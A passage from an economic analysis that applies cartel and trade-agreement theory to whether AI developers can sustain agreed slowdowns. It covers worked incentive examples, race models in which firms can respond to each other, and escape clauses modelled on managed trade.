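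| OpenAI's two-week training pause, announced in August | Act | Lost training time, though it followed a serious security failure |
| Anthropic's outside evaluators, September | Promise, since begun | Exposes its work to outsiders but causes little direct delay |
| OpenAI's decision not to sell shares in 2026 | Act | Postpones one source of money; private investors remain |
| OpenAI's September pause in training and testing | Act | A "real competitive cost", by its own account |
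| OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra | Act | Lost sales, at least until customers could use GPT-6.2 |
| White House accord, 29 September | Promise | None from signing |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November | Act | At least six weeks, if it would otherwise have started on time |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, November | Promise | Up to two weeks for each frontier model |
| OpenAI's proposed limits, November | Proposal | None until companies agree on a limit |

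OpenAI's pauses probably set it back somewhat, but they are weak evidence of how it treats its rivals. A company whose agents have just broken into other people's systems has good reasons to stop and repair its security even if it has no competitors. It may also want to reassure its staff. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several safety leaders who had recently left OpenAI when it paused in August.

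Anthropic's pretraining delay is a better example of restraint, because Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted it. Its timing is harder to interpret. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, noted that the announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. Anthropic had already sold its shares by then, so the news could no longer lower the price it received for them. Fortune reported that the shares stood about 45% above the offer price on 4 December. Other news could explain that gain, but it doesn't suggest that investors expected a six-week delay to do the company serious harm.

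### A promise with no number in it

When PPC exceeded its agreed share of the South African cement market, the other producers could call it cheating. AI developers had not agreed on how capable a model could be in November or how long a company should wait before releasing the next one, so there was no agreement for OpenAI to break by releasing GPT-6.2 Astra or for Anthropic to keep by delaying its pretraining.

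The companies also don't all mean the same thing by pacing. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, praised OpenAI's August pause and argued that pacing means taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delaying by a fixed amount. By that definition, a one-week pause could be adequate and a two-month pause inadequate, depending on whether the company met the standard. To judge a pause, outsiders would need to know the standard as well as the pause's length.

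To judge whether an AI developer kept a promise to slow down, outsiders would need to know what it would have done otherwise. Economists who study a cartel can compare its prices with those before it formed or after it ended. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be its original training schedule, which outsiders rarely see. Without it, an increase in releases could mean that restraint had failed, or that progress had become so fast that even companies that had slowed down had more to release.

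The period is also very short, with only twelve weeks between Amodei's first essay and early December. Anthropic's pretraining delay would not end until January at the earliest. Capabilities, security incidents and political pressure all increased during those weeks, so even a clear change in the companies' behaviour would have several possible causes. A developer that held back during this period could still give way soon after, and one that released a model could still accept a strict limit later.

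Early in September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Anthropic's 14-day wait comes closest to that because it has a stated length. An evaluator working inside the company could check it by comparing the day a model finished training with the day researchers first used it to improve the next one. But Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, and it calls the wait an experiment.

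## What a capability jump does to the incentive to hold back

If AI developers agreed on a pace, a capability jump would tempt each of them to break the agreement, as a boom tempts a cartel member. Whether they broke it would also depend on how the jump changed what came afterwards.

### The incentive constraint for AI developers

In the constraint G ≤ δL/(1 − δ), the gain from cheating, G, is what a developer gets by training or releasing a stronger model while its rivals hold back. It might win customers and investors, and it could use the new model to speed up its own research. L is what restraint is worth to the developer in each period, for example because it lowers the risk of a disaster that would ruin the developer too. The punishment is that its rivals stop holding back. The discount factor, δ, depends on how soon they would notice and respond, how much the developer's owners care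 about later profits, and how likely the developer is to stay in business.

Unlike cartel members, who restrict output to make money from their customers, developers who slow down for safety give up revenue, and most of the benefit goes to people outside the companies. L includes only the part that the developer would feel, so restraint can fail even when its total value far exceeds the gain from breaking it. But outsiders who benefit from restraint also have a reason to enforce it. A government could fine a developer for exceeding a limit, whereas no court will uphold a cartel's quotas.

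The punishment may also be weaker. A petrol station that undercuts its neighbour sells more only until the neighbour responds, but a developer that gets ahead may stay ahead, especially if its models help build their successors. Its rivals may not notice in time, because a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it. If they do respond by racing, they add to the danger they had slowed down to avoid.

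### Three kinds of jump

Suppose restraint is worth 10 a period to each developer and the discount factor is 0.8. A developer that breaks the agreement gives up future benefits worth 0.8 × 10/0.2 = 40 today, so it won't cheat for an ordinary gain of 25. The table shows what happens when a jump doubles that gain.

| Situation | Gain from cheating | Future at stake | Discount factor needed | Does restraint hold? |
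|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary period | 25 | 40 | 0.71 | Yes |
| Jump that soon passes | 50 | 40 | 0.83 | No |
| Jump that also raises the value of restraint to 15 a period | 50 | 60 | 0.77 | Yes |
| The same jump, if cheating has an even chance of ending the contest for good | 50 | 30 | 0.87 | No |

A temporary capability jump corresponds to the boom in Rotemberg and Saloner's model. It might be a training method that one developer discovers and its rivals will work out within months.

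When a capability jump also makes restraint more valuable, it resembles lasting growth in Bagwell and Staiger's model of the business cycle, where expecting a better future helps firms collude now. Restraint could become more valuable because a race between stronger models would be more dangerous or because, as Amodei argues, safety researchers could make better use of the extra time.

In the last case, half the time a developer that cheats gains a lead that nobody can close, and it then loses nothing if a race follows. This halves the stake from 60 to 30. The temptation of 50 leaves out what the developer would gain by winning the whole contest, so the true temptation would be larger.

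Even the prospect of a jump can weaken restraint. Suppose each future period has a 10% chance of a jump so large that everyone abandons the agreement for good. Restraint worth 10 a period then has a future value of only 25.7, barely above the gain of 25 from breaking the agreement in an ordinary period. If the chance is 20%, the value falls to 17.8 and restraint fails immediately, before any jump occurs.

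A funding slump could do the same without any change in technology. A developer with a 20% chance of running out of money each period would have a discount factor of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which again leaves 17.8 at stake. It would be impatient for the same reason as an airline close to bankruptcy. But a slump might also lower the gain from cheating, because a developer short of money may not be able to afford the training run that would put it ahead. Restraint would survive if the gain fell from 25 to below 17.8.

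### Races that end with a winner

The best-known early model of an AI race, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016, has only one period. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the model. Each competitor has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If a disaster follows, every competitor gets nothing.

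Suppose one developer has a capability of 0.9 and another has 0.6, and the winner is the one with the higher score, measured as capability minus safety level. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, the first wins by 0.1 to −0.2. The second can overtake it by cutting safety to 0.4, and the first can then retake the lead by cutting its own to 0.6. If they carried on until the second had no safety left, the first could still win with a safety level just under 0.3, its lead in capability. They compete only once, so neither can threaten to punish the other later, and only the fear of disaster gives them a reason to hold back.

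*To regulate or not* (2019) models the race over many rounds. Developers must complete a set number of steps to reach supremacy in some field, and those that ignore safety move faster and avoid its cost. If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, a 30-step race takes 20 rounds instead of 30. The model distinguishes races with a near finish from those with a distant one. This distinction also matters for the incentive constraint, because a threat to retaliate in later rounds deters less as the finish approaches.

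More recent work models the firms in more detail but often keeps the single prize. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide their resources between speed and safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can.) Above a certain number of firms, they race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off.

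In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates how much a race might shorten the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff. A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

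Gan measures the danger by its cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe. For the racing companies this is about 1.39, or a 75% chance of catastrophe. Taking a month longer would lower the hazard by about 0.083 and the chance of catastrophe by about 2 percentage points. If a company ignored the prize for arriving first and counted only its own third of the danger, then at Gan's monthly discount rate of 0.25% it would accept a month's delay for any reduction in the hazard above 0.0075. Gan attributes the rest of the hurry to the contest. But this result is partly built in, because Gan assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, then set the companies' sensitivity to the contest to produce that share. Each company also chooses its share only once, so none can retaliate.

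Models differ on whether a larger danger would slow the race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors deploy early however large the possible catastrophe is, because the winner gains so much and coming second is so damaging. Adding a disaster to the earlier example shows one way this can happen. If breaking the agreement creates a 10% chance of losing future profits worth 300, the expected loss is 30. Together with the 30 already at stake in the last case, that makes 60, which is enough to deter a gain of 50. But if a developer's rival is about to release an equally dangerous model anyway, the developer faces the same risk whatever it does, so the expected loss from the disaster drops out of the comparison.

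### Races in which rivals can respond

A developer's restraint can reduce the danger if its rival responds by slowing down too. The model closest to the theory of collusion, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), allows for this response. Two firms choose how fast to advance at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety advances at a fixed, slower rate that neither firm controls. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

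Suppose safety advances at half of full speed. A firm that races instead of keeping level with safety adds 6 percentage points a year to its profit growth if its rival keeps to the slower pace, but only 3 points if its rival races too. The outcome depends on the risk of disaster while capability is ahead of safety:

- Below 3% a year, the firms can't sustain permanent restraint, because they earn more by racing together than by pacing together.
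- Between 3% and 6%, they may pace or race, depending on what each expects the other to do.
- Above 6%, they can still pace, but permanent racing is no longer stable. A leading firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

In the middle range, the threat to race forever after any breach is enough to make both firms hold back, as long as each can immediately see what the other is doing.

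A capability jump that makes further advances more profitable raises both of these thresholds, so a danger that used to keep the firms pacing may no longer be enough. A jump that makes AI more dangerous has the opposite effect. But if the jump leaves safety far behind, the firms may stop holding back altogether. With a risk of 3.5% a year and a discount rate of 10%, two equally advanced firms would pause for up to about 13 months to let safety catch up. If safety needed longer, they would race, because they would lose growth during a pause while their existing models remained dangerous.

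Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can't see each other's models until some time after they are developed. At a risk of 3.5%, pacing survives if that delay is less than about two and a half years. At 3.1%, the delay must be less than about six months. A firm that races in secret builds a lead that its rival can never close, because neither can go faster than full speed. Evaluators inside the companies can therefore directly help sustain restraint by shortening the delay. The model includes only the profits that firms would lose in a disaster. Firms that also cared about harm to others would find it easier to hold back.

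*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that stopping is permanent. It begins with Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor joined it. In the model, a firm that stops keeps earning from the technology it has already built. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If the news travels slowly enough, both may continue until disaster strikes, because neither expects that stopping would prompt the other to stop in time.

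Holding back also depends on trust. If each firm thinks its rival is likely enough to be a fanatic who will never stop, every possible outcome is a race to disaster. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because a firm that expects to learn quickly when its rival stops may wait for the rival to stop first. At moderate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can therefore destroy an agreement to stop early, though very fast detection restores it.

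Restraint can also weaken while capabilities stand still. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development while computing power keeps doubling every six months. At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After two years it would need less than six, because it would have 16 times the computing power. The other country therefore has less time to discover a breach and respond, and has to spend more on monitoring to deter one.

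In Gan's example, the monitoring is worth its cost for the first 18.9 months. Halving the cost extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These figures come from an invented scenario, but the mechanism applies to any pause that limits models without limiting chips. A country that broke such a pause would get a capability jump that had been building up throughout it.

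The evidence from people playing such games is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development earned more immediately and moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one. It also increased the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round. A player who suffered the setback lost the prize and everything earned in the race, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which repeats the game with language models as players.

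Fernández Domingos and Han had expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Players reacted more to each other than to the level of risk. In the fullest version of the analysis, a rival's unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafe work in the next round. Players who fell behind also took more risks, though that result was only just significant in one version of the analysis and was not significant in another.

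These patterns came from analyses the researchers had not planned. The risk was also private, so one player's recklessness couldn't ruin the other. The experiment supports the idea that one breach leads to another, but it can't show whether a shared danger would hold real developers back.

### Limits that loosen by rule

A cartel that can lower its price partway in a boom may survive where one with a single fixed price would collapse. In *A Theory of Managed Trade*, Bagwell and Staiger (1988) applied the same reasoning to governments that promise each other low tariffs. A large country can gain by taxing imports because foreign sellers lower their prices and so bear part of the tax. It gains more when it imports more, so a surge in trade tempts it to break its promise. If the agreement allows higher tariffs during the surge, the country has less to gain by breaking it, and cooperation survives.

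*Self-Enforcing Trade Agreements* (Bown and Crowley, 2013) sets out a version of the model with straight-line supply and demand. Suppose governments can only just sustain free trade when it would bring 60 units of trade. If a surge would raise trade to 80 units under free trade, and each government would charge a tax of 8 without an agreement, the agreement has to allow a tax of 2. Trade is then 70 units, compared with 40 if the agreement had collapsed. If the surge would raise free trade to 100 units, the agreement has to allow a tax of 4, compared with 10 without an agreement, and trade is 80 units instead of 50.

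World trade rules contain exceptions that work this way. They let governments exceed their tariff limits to counter unfairly cheap imports (antidumping tariffs) or to protect an industry from a surge in imports (safeguards). Bown and Crowley studied how the United States used these exceptions against 49 countries from 1997 to 2006. When import growth was one standard deviation faster, the probability of an antidumping tariff was 35% higher. The tariffs were also much less likely for products whose imports were usually volatile, as the theory predicts.

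Governments might raise tariffs in a surge simply because the affected industries complain. Bown and Crowley's results held when they controlled for employment, inventories and industry concentration. The results show that governments used the exceptions when the model predicts they would, but not that the agreements would have collapsed without them.

The earlier AI example shows what such a clause could achieve. Suppose a temporary jump in capability occurs in one period out of ten and raises the gain from cheating from 25 to 50, and that loosening the limit reduces both this gain and the value of restraint by the same proportion.

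| What the agreement does in a jump | Future at stake in every period |
|---|---|
| Ends for good at the first jump | 25.7 |
| Lapses for that period, then resumes | 36 |
| Loosens by about a fifth, then tightens again | 39.1 |

Loosening the agreement by a fifth during a jump lowers the gain from cheating to 39.1, just low enough to deter cheating. If jumps came in one period out of five, an agreement that ended at the first jump would fail before any jump arrived, but an agreement that loosened by about a quarter during jumps would still hold.

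Anthropic's promise to delay while it is ahead already has a kind of escape clause, but it releases the company completely and at its own discretion. A clause modeled on managed trade would state in advance what counts as a capability jump, how far the limit loosens and when it tightens again.

The objection is that this loosens restraint just when it matters most. A temporary tariff costs money and a government can remove it later, but developers can't undo a discovery made during a jump, and the disaster they fear may be permanent. In Gan's model of racing companies, 18 months at full speed carries a 29% chance of catastrophe in the first 15 months and, if the world survives those, a 65% chance in the last three. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in those last three months, so a limit that loosened then would fail to protect people from most of the danger.

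A defender could reply that a slightly looser limit is better than none, if none is the real alternative. That reply is stronger if the danger grows steadily with the speed of progress than if disaster strikes when AI passes some unknown threshold, because slightly faster progress could be enough to cross it. Managed trade also relies on surges that end, and if each capability jump leads to another, the limit never tightens again.

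OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 avoids part of this problem because it loosens limits as safety methods improve, regardless of how tempting it is to cheat. It then needs some other way to make cheating unattractive. In the example, a temporary jump makes the gain from cheating exceed the value of the future at stake by 10, so a certain fine of 10 would preserve full restraint. If cheating has an even chance of ending the contest for good, the gap is 20. But a developer that won outright might be too powerful to fine. If the government could collect only when the cheater failed to win, the fine would have to be 40.
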